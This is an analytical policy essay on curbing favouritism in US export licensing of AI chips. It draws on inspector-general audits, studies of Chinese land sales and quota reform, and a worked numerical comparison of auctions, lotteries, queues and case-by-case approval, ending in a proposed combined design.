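An alert from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019), covers more than 100 meetings and phone calls between officials and interested companies over 13 months. Officials kept no official record of what they discussed in any of them. BIS changed one of its criteria for screening requests within days of hearing from an objector, and the inspector general found no sign that importers had a chance to comment. BIS also reconsidered several exclusions it had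 already approved, at an objector's request, though its rules allowed no appeals. The inspector general found no evidence that BIS reversed any of them, and described an appearance of improper influence rather than proof of it.

These findings are compatible with the study of donations, because Fotak and colleagues counted political spending by companies that asked for exclusions, while the inspector general was most worried about contacts from companies that objected. Comparing applicants can easily miss a favour to someone who wants an application refused.

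A fuller audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), examined 115 of 9,282 contested exclusion requests. In 67 of them (58%), the International Trade Administration had not recorded how it decided whether American producers could supply enough of the product. Its senior officials could change a recommendation without recording why. In one case, two experts advised approval because the objector's welded pipe couldn't replace the seamless pipe the importer needed. The agency recommended refusal anyway and could not tell the auditors why.

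Such refusals can be expensive. One importer of tinplate, the coated steel used for food cans, said it had paid more than $40 million in tariffs after BIS refused its requests. It was still testing whether the American supplier's product was good enough. Contested requests took an average of 270 days, compared with the department's benchmark of 106.

Missing reasons make favouritism very hard to rule out, though they don't prove it. The inspector general's proposed remedies would suit chip licensing well, especially as BIS decides both chip licences and the cases the inspector general reviewed. BIS should record every discussion with an interested company, follow a formal process before changing its criteria, and either treat its decisions as final or give everyone the same right of appeal.

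### Discounts for connected buyers

When officials sell something, an auditor can also compare the prices buyers paid. *Busting the “Princelings”* (Chen and Kung, 2019) compares prices in more than a million land sales by Chinese local governments between 2004 and 2016. Companies with ties to relatives of members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, paid 55% to 60% less than others for comparable land. Provincial party secretaries who gave the discounts were 23% more likely to be promoted to national office.

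The comparison accounted for each plot's size, quality, use and city, and the date and method of sale. A stricter version used only plots within 500 metres of land that a connected company had bought, because neighbouring plots should have similar roads, schools and customers.

Manso (2025), in *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, found that 388,903 of the 1,208,621 rows in the data were exact copies of others, including about half of the sales to connected companies. Some of the copies described separate but identical plots, but many counted the same sale more than once. When Manso removed all the copies, the discount for connected companies on neighbouring plots fell only from 57.0% to 55.3%. At that discount, a connected company paid about 45 yuan where another buyer paid 100.

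The plots that connected companies bought may still have been worse in ways the data don't show, or the companies may have promised the city something in return. Two further results help to test these explanations. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Has Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign been effective?* reports that ties to the Politburo's inner Standing Committee brought an extra discount of 17% to 20%. Discounts also shrank after President Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign began in 2012. Manso's figures imply that discounts on neighbouring plots were about 27% under officials Xi appointed and about 59% under others. Land quality doesn't depend on who appointed the local party secretary, so favouritism is by far the most likely explanation for most of the discount.

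The discount was about as large after the connected politician had retired. This may be because retired leaders keep their influence, or because the companies had some other advantage that the study didn't measure.

Price comparisons would reveal favouritism in chip licences only if companies paid different prices. If every company pays the same 25%, a favoured company gains by getting more chips or easier conditions, so the auditor should compare those.

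### Quick resale

Auditors can also check whether winners resell their awards. A company that resells immediately probably paid too little or never meant to use what it won. This suggests favouritism only if connected winners do it more often than others. If 30 of 60 connected winners (50%) resell within six months but only 8 of 40 others (20%) do, the auditor should ask what the connected companies had told officials about their plans.

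The quick sales by Royal Mail's priority investors showed that the selection had failed, but not whether officials had been partial or just naive.

The closest parallel in chip licensing is the House Foreign Affairs Committee's complaint that Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts". There seems to be no published study of how often licensed chips are resold, and a reseller that breaks its licence conditions has good reason to hide the sale.

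Location tracking could make this easier to check. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would require advanced chips sent abroad to be trackable. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for government audits. But tracking can't detect a sale of the company that owns the chips, or an undisclosed customer who uses them remotely.

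### Ending the officials' power to choose

When a government abolishes a licence, auditors get an unusually good test for favouritism. Until 2005, importing countries limited how much clothing and textiles China could sell them, and the Chinese government divided these quotas among its exporters. *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform* (Khandelwal, Schott and Wei, 2013) compares exports before and after the quotas ended.

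If a shirt cost the licensed companies $4 to make and everyone else $5, the licensed companies should have expanded most when the quota ended. If newcomers instead took most of the growth and charged less, officials had probably given the licences to the wrong companies.

Khandelwal and colleagues found the second pattern. Exports surged and prices fell, mainly because of companies entering the market, after allowing for those that left. This doesn't fit a model in which officials had given quotas to the most productive exporters. In their model, a substantial share of the industry's productivity gain comes from ending the misallocation, and the rest from ending the limits themselves. In a summary for VoxEU, they conclude that the way officials assigned quotas greatly magnified the losses from the quotas themselves.

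The study shows waste but not its cause, which might have been officials favouring friends or just renewing old licences year after year. The test would also be less reliable for chips. If the United States stopped requiring licences and sales to new buyers rose sharply, many of those buyers might be ones officials had refused for good security reasons.

### Who can see the licence records

All these tests need records that outsiders rarely see. The confidentiality clause of the Export Control Reform Act, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, keeps licence applications and decisions from the public unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. It also exempts them from freedom-of-information requests.

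| Who | What they can see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| A refused applicant | The reason for its own refusal | Its own case |
| Rival applicants and the public | Only what the commerce secretary releases | Whatever they receive |
| Congressional committees responsible for export controls | Any licence record, if the chair or senior minority member asks | Confidential records only if the full committee finds secrecy contrary to the national interest |
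| GAO | The same records, within its general legal limits | Confidential details only to Congress |
| The inspector general | The department's internal files | Audit findings, without confidential details |

The minority party can therefore obtain records but can't publish them on its own. In December 2025 Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on the two main committees, used this right to demand the H200 licensing records (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). They also asked for a briefing before BIS approved any licence.

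The public had to wait until Mast's committee published the figures in November 2026. In its announcement, the committee cited Mast's own authority, but the law requires a finding by the full committee. According to RedState, the committee said it had made one.

Publication thus depends on whether a committee's majority wants it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in November. They will therefore control these committees from January. They may publish more, but they will have a reason to choose the records that most embarrass the administration. A fixed publication schedule would be fairer.

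In August 2025, Congress required BIS to report on some applications, naming the applicant, the buyer, the value and the decision. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing* suggest that this covers only buyers that are in arms-embargoed countries and on one of two Commerce Department blacklists. It would apparently not cover a company that appears only on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, as Tencent did when BIS approved chips for it.

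More information is public about weapons export licences than about chip export licences. Under the arms-export rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, the government normally can't withhold from the public which countries its licences cover, or the types and quantities of weapons. BIS could disclose the same details about chip licences.

American courts are less help than India's were. The U.S. Code exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge unfair decisions by federal agencies. An applicant refused a licence can still argue that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers, but those claims are much harder to win than a complaint that officials treated two similar companies differently.

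### A 30-day review by Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress examine some licences before BIS grants them. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House bill, as introduced, would require the Commerce Department to notify committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports. Congress could block a licence in that time by passing a joint resolution. The bill is modelled on Congress's review of foreign arms sales, according to Newsmax.

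Congress would rarely manage to block a licence, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. The main benefit would be early notice, which would have let committees ask why BIS planned to approve chips for Tencent while the decision could still be changed.

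The review would also create another opportunity for lobbying. A company could ask friendly members to leave its licence alone, and a rival could ask others to oppose it. A member might hint that they would drop their objections if the company built a factory in their district. Nvidia has already spent heavily on fighting one chip bill in Congress, so it would very likely lobby over a vote on its own licences.

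Delay also costs money. If 50,000 finished chips that rent for $4 an hour each sit in a warehouse for 30 days, the buyer loses up to $144 million in revenue. Roll Call reports that Representative Darrell Issa, who voted "present" when the committee approved the bill 42 to 2, warned that "Congress is not a good regulator". He suggested holding the review at the start of the application process so that it wouldn't delay production.

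A former congressman makes a broader objection in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and writes that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that more licensing steps would push chip buyers away in the same way. His warning about broad controls is fair, but giving a committee a month's notice would add little to them, especially if BIS could review the application at the same time.

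On balance, early notice seems worthwhile for large licences. Members and their staff should have to log contacts with applicants and their rivals, as BIS should, because otherwise the lobbying would move to where nobody records it.

It isn't clear whether the review will become law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's defence bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act and that the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final package, Eastland reports. The current version would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. As of 5 December, both chambers still had to vote and the final text was not public, so the 30-day review may have been dropped.

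### Appeals, cancellation and penalties

If an audit finds favouritism, the office has to decide how to help the companies that lost and what to do about those that won. An appeal is the cheapest remedy because it can correct a mistake before anybody ships chips or builds a data centre. The reviewer should come from outside the office that made the decision, see the whole file, and have a short deadline, perhaps 30 days.

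Appeals work badly when the office has already allocated everything, because it can then help one company only by taking chips from another. An office with 100,000 chips to license could hold back 5,000 until all appeals are over. Companies that win their appeals would get licences from this reserve, and the office could offer the rest in the next round.

The law allows the Commerce Department to attach conditions to licences and, more drastically, to suspend or revoke them, according to the text on govinfo. Revoking a licence works well if the chips haven't shipped yet, but it doesn't bring back chips that are already in a Chinese data centre. It therefore makes sense to ship large orders in stages and check each stage before allowing the next.

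Cancelling every licence in a round can hurt companies that did nothing wrong, as it did in India. Suppose an office has issued ten licences and two of the winners bribed an official. If the other eight have each spent $50 million on buildings and power, cancelling all ten puts $400 million invested by honest companies at risk. The office should cancel only the two corrupt licences and offer those chips again.

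If the office can't separate honest winners from dishonest ones, for example because an official leaked the rules to an unknown number of applicants, it may have to repeat the whole round. It should refund the fees of companies it has no reason to suspect, let them finish shipments that have passed security checks, and use fines on the guilty to compensate the rest. Otherwise, honest companies will offer less for every future licence because they could lose it through somebody else's crime.

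Losing the licence is also a weak punishment. Suppose a company can get a $500 million licence only by cheating, and has a 10% chance of being caught before it profits. If the only penalty is cancellation, cheating is worth $450 million on average, so a fine would have to exceed $4.5 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. With a 50% chance of being caught, a fine of just over $500 million would be enough. Few courts would impose the larger fine, so making cheating easier to detect, through logs of meetings and written reasons for decisions, may deter more of it than harsher penalties would.

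## The same licences allocated under each rule

Audits and fines matter less when a rule leaves little to gain from cheating. An invented example shows how much there is to gain under each rule. An office has 100,000 licences, each for one chip, and five companies have passed its security checks. Each company wants 40,000 licences, so total demand is twice the supply. A licence is worth $12,000 to company A, $9,000 to B, $7,000 to C, $4,000 to D and $2,000 to E. The office charges a flat fee of $1,000 a licence unless it holds an auction.

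The licences are worth the most, $980 million in total, if A and B get everything they want and C gets the remaining 20,000. A then gets $480 million of value, B $360 million and C $140 million.

| Rule | Licences (thousands) | Value in use ($ million) | Government gets | Companies keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-price auction, truthful bids | A 40, B 40, C 20 | 980 | 700 | 280 |
| Random order, on average | 20 each | 680 | 100 | 580 |
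| First come, first served, with a leak | D 40, E 40, A 20 | 480 | 100 | 380 |
| The same, with resale | A 40, B 40, C 20 | 980 | 100 | 880 |
| Case-by-case, well-informed official | A 40, B 40, C 20 | 980 | 100 | 880 |
| Case-by-case, official who favours E | A 40, B 20, E 40 | 740 | 100 | 640 |

### Auction, lottery and queue

In the auction, C wins 20,000 licences. Its bid for another 20,000 is the highest losing bid, so every winner pays $7,000 per licence, a price at which C gains nothing. If C had bid for only 20,000, the price would have fallen to D's $4,000 and government revenue to $400 million, but the same companies would still have won. The auction is therefore more certain to allocate licences to good users than to raise $700 million.

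If the office serves the companies in random order, the first two get 40,000 licences each and the third gets 20,000. Each company gets 20,000 on average, and the average licence is worth $6,800 to its holder. One draw in 30 gives the best result, $980 million. Another one in 30 puts D and E in the first two places and C third, which gives $380 million. Cutting every request in half would produce $680 million every time.

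First come, first served does worse when the wrong companies learn the opening time early. D and E file first and take 80,000 licences, and A gets the last 20,000. After fees, D gains $120 million and E gains $40 million.

A, B and C then buy all 80,000 licences from D and E at about $7,000 each, and this resale raises value in use to $980 million. D and E receive $560 million for licences that cost them $80 million, a gain of $480 million. B pays $280 million for its licences, as it would have in the auction, but the money goes to the insiders instead of the public.

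Resale also makes the leak more valuable. Without resale, E would gain $20 million on average from a random order and $40 million with the tip, so the tip is worth $20 million to it. With resale, those gains rise to $120 million and $240 million, so the tip is worth $120 million. Resale also gives a company with no use for chips as much reason to look for a tip as one that needs them.

### A well-informed official and a captured one

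An official who knows what each company would do with the chips can match the auction's $980 million, but that takes a lot of information. E can claim that a chip is worth $13,000 to it, and unlike a bidder, it won't have to pay accordingly.

The official's main advantage is being able to judge harm that bids don't reflect. Say there is a 10% chance that A will pass its chips to a weapons programme, which would do $4 billion of damage. The expected damage is $400 million. Without A, the best use of the licences is 40,000 each for B and C and 20,000 for D, worth $720 million. Including A adds only $260 million to that, which is less than the expected damage, so the official should refuse A.

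A captured official, meaning one who serves an applicant instead of the public, can favour that applicant without doing anything outrageous. In the last row of the table, such an official grants E's full request, grants A's in full because A is obviously the strongest applicant, and leaves 20,000 for B. The licences are worth $740 million in use, more than the lottery's average, so the round looks respectable. But the favour gives E $40 million and costs B and C a total of $280 million.

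The two officials can look the same from outside. Eastland and Ford reported that in 2026 officials met Tencent's request in full but cut Alibaba's heavily. Either a careful reading of intelligence or favouritism could produce that pattern.

### When not to sell to the highest bidder

Economists have found several conditions under which selling to the highest bidder is the wrong choice. Harm to third parties is the most relevant to chips. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models a seller whose buyers care who else gets the item. Its example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and received American aid and, reportedly, the cancellation of about $900 million of Russian debt.

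In their model, if one buyer values the item at $100 million but its purchase would cost two neighbours $150 million and $80 million, the seller does better to keep it, because the neighbours would together pay up to $230 million to prevent the sale. An export office doesn't collect such payments, but it can still compare a buyer's gain with the harm to others, and most of the people whom a diverted chip might harm will never bid in its auction. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi made a similar objection to the 15% charge on H20 sales, saying that the government should prohibit dangerous sales, not make money from them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025).

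Another condition is that bids reflect wealth more than need. Martin Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective*, defined the ideal share for each person as what they would buy if all incomes were equal. Equal rations miss this ideal because needs differ, and a market misses it because incomes differ. Comparing the average squared errors gives a simple formula:

advantage of a price = 2 × variance of demand among people with equal incomes − variance of demand among everyone

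If requests have a standard deviation of 3,000 chips among applicants with similar budgets and 4,000 among all applicants, the result is 18 million − 16 million = 2 million, which is positive, so a price works slightly better. If the standard deviation among all applicants is 5,000, the result is −7 million and equal rations work better. Weitzman had goods such as medical care and education in mind, and the formula fits university computing time better than commercial licences. The formula also leaves out what happens to the revenue, which he warned "might just be the most relevant consideration of all".

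Che, Gale and Kim (2012), in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents*, consider buyers who would use a good well but can't raise the cash. They compare a market with a lottery, and find that the answer depends on resale. To put numbers on this, let each applicant's budget and the value it puts on a licence fall anywhere between zero and $10,000, independently and with every amount equally likely. There are four applicants for each licence. Their formulas then give these results:

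| Method | Average value of a licence to its final holder |
|---|---|
| Free lottery, no resale | $5,000 |
| Market sale | $7,500 |
| Free lottery, with resale | about $7,830 |
| Best possible | $8,750 |

The lottery with resale does best because some poor applicants with good projects draw a licence and keep it, while those with weak projects sell theirs. Without resale, the lottery is the worst of the three methods. Since export controls restrict resale, this is an argument against using a lottery for most chip licences.

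In the model, even with free resale, the advantage of the best possible scheme over an ordinary market shrinks towards zero as more speculators, meaning outsiders with no use for the good, enter.

Fairness between rich and poor is another reason to charge less than the market price. In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) compare the social value of a dollar in the recipient's hands with that of a dollar in the government's. Cheap or free allocation can be best if a visible sign such as low income identifies a group that needs money more than the government does, and everyone in the group wants the good. It can also be best if a low bid is strong evidence of poverty. Neither condition usually holds for companies, so Akbarpour et al. expect a government to do best by selling spectrum licences and oil leases to the highest bidders, perhaps holding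 some back to raise the price.

In their worked example, a government should give out only a small share of the goods at random. If a dollar is worth as much to the government as to the average member of the group, that share never exceeds about 20%, however strongly the government favours those who would pay least. If a dollar is worth twice as much to the government, the limit is about 10%. The example concerns goods such as housing, so we can't take a figure for chips from it, but it suggests that a lottery should be a minor part of any scheme.

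### A combined design

An office could sell most licences to screened bidders and keep a small lottery for applicants who can't compete on price. Each step removes a different way for insiders to gain.

The office publishes the total first, so that nobody can lobby for a larger one after seeing the demand. Every likely winner would have a reason to lobby. In the example, another 20,000 licences would all go to C and cut the auction price from $7,000 to $4,000, which would be worth $120 million each to A, B and C.

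A fixed total can go out of date, but a formula can update it without a private meeting. In an August 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which China could buy only chips at most slightly better than the best it could make at scale. The committee also proposed a limit on China's total computing power. Companies would then lobby over the estimates of what China can make, so the office should publish those too. When an item attracts only a few small applications a year, case-by-case approval without any total is simpler and does little harm.

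The next step is a security screen with written criteria. Under the January 2026 rule, officials may refuse a company that meets every condition, but here they would have to admit it to the auction. A company would therefore gain much less by privately persuading officials. However, a front company could learn from the published criteria what to fake.

Case-by-case judgement remains better when the risk depends on secret intelligence or on quantity. If A has a secure building for only 20,000 chips, an official can approve 20,000, which isn't possible under a simple pass-or-fail test. The office can keep much of this flexibility by giving A its own limit before anyone bids.

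### The auction and the lottery

The office then auctions 90,000 licences, with a cap of 35,000 for each corporate group and a published reserve price of $5,000 per licence. If everyone bids truthfully, A and B win 35,000 each and C wins 20,000, and all three pay $7,000 per licence. The auction removes most of the gain from under-pricing, which was worth $480 million to D and E in the queue with resale.

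The cap limits how much any one company can gain from a leak or a lenient screen. It reduces the total value of the allocation by $35 million, because 10,000 licences go to C instead of A and B. A tighter cap could cost the government much more. With a cap of 30,000 licences, A, B and C would each get the maximum, and no losing bid would be above the reserve. The price would fall to the reserve of $5,000, and auction revenue would fall from $630 million to $450 million. Because the reserve would then determine the price, an independent valuer should set it.

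Officials must also choose the auction format before they know which licences are most in demand. *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market* describes research by Cai, Henderson and Zhang on land sales in 15 Chinese cities between 2003 and 2007. They found that officials diverted the most desirable plots to a two-stage auction that was easier to corrupt, and many of those auctions had only one bidder.

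The office should keep bids sealed and bidders anonymous, even to its own staff, until bidding closes. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026), which studies auctions among blockchain traders, explains that an auctioneer who sees the highest bid can let a friend bid after seeing it, and that one who knows who the bidders are can make side deals. Honest bidders who expect this may bid differently or stay away. An auction also needs several real competitors. If there are only one or two, case-by-case approval at a price based on an independent valuation is the better rule.

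The remaining 10,000 licences go into a lottery for small companies and laboratories outside the original five, at the flat fee of $1,000. Since nobody chooses the winners, knowing someone in the office gives little advantage once the list of entrants is final. If these users get $3,000 of value from each licence, the lottery costs $40 million in value, because C would have got $7,000 from each. It also costs the government $60 million in revenue. The lottery is worthwhile for the public only if the small users' work has wider benefits of at least $4,000 a chip.

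Long application forms would be a poor substitute for the draw. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) shows that a lottery can give the best worst-case result when a regulator doesn't know how the burden of an ordeal, such as waiting, relates to need. Expert review is better than a lottery when projects differ greatly in quality and reviewers can tell which are good, as they often can with large requests for research computing.

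With both parts, the licences are worth $905 million in use and the government receives $640 million. If C cuts its request to 20,000, the reserve price still guarantees the government $460 million.

### Calendar and recusal

A fixed calendar removes the head start that D and E had, but it has to cover every stage. Chinese officials announced land auctions about 20 working days ahead but often gave the exact start of the first stage much later, according to *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market* (2026). A calendar also makes companies wait, which can be serious for a company whose chips have failed. Officials should therefore handle urgent replacements for existing licence holders case by case, outside the calendar.

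Recusal means an official with a personal stake in a matter takes no part in it. The stake might be shares, a relative's job, a recent employer or talks about a future job. American ethics rules already require most officials to stay out of a case involving an employer they left within the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, though their agency can authorise them to take part.

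In this design, recusal matters most before the auction. If an official finds a pretext to exclude C, A and B are the only bidders left above the reserve. The price falls to $5,000, A and B each gain $70 million, and 20,000 licences go unsold. Recusal must therefore cover the people who write the criteria, set the caps and value the licences, as well as those who screen companies.

Each official should check the list of applicants and declare any ties before opening a file. The office should publish who stepped aside and who took over, so that others can tell whether the recusal happened. The replacement should come from another department, because a deputy who depends on the recused official for promotion will probably know what that official wants.

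Recusal can leave a small office without its only specialist on a subject, though she could still answer factual questions in writing, with her answers on file, while somebody else decides. Recusal also does nothing about a superior who has a conflict and doesn't step aside. These limits matter even more under case-by-case approval, where the official also decides quantities and conditions, so an office that can't find enough officials without conflicts shouldn't rely on that rule.

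### Published awards and limits on resale

After each round, the office publishes who won, how many licences they got and what they paid. In the example with the captured official, C would see that E had received 40,000 licences and could demand an explanation. Publication has a commercial drawback because rivals learn how fast a company is expanding. Publishing every losing bid would help cartel members check on one another, so the office should give losing bids only to its auditor. If a buyer's identity is secret for good security reasons, case-by-case approval with a confidential report to Congress is better.

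Limits on resale deter people who enter only to sell. Auction winners have already paid about the market price, so they have little to gain from a quick sale. The office can let them sell to other companies that have passed the screen. A lottery winner who pays $1,000 could resell at about $7,000, so the lottery needs a stricter rule.

Che and colleagues suggest banning resale for part of the good's life. If a chip lasts five years and loses value evenly, the ban would have to last six-sevenths of that time, or a little over four years, to stop a speculator who pays a $1,000 fee from making a profit. With a $5,000 fee, about 17 months would be enough. Chips usually lose value faster at first, so shorter bans might be enough.

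At the $1,000 fee, banning resale of lottery licences altogether is simpler. A winner that can't use its licences would return them for a refund, and the office would offer them to the next applicant in the draw. The ban will leave some licences with weaker users, which is another reason to keep the lottery small. Officials should still decide transfers case by case when a licence holder goes bankrupt or another company buys it, because the office might not have admitted the new owner.
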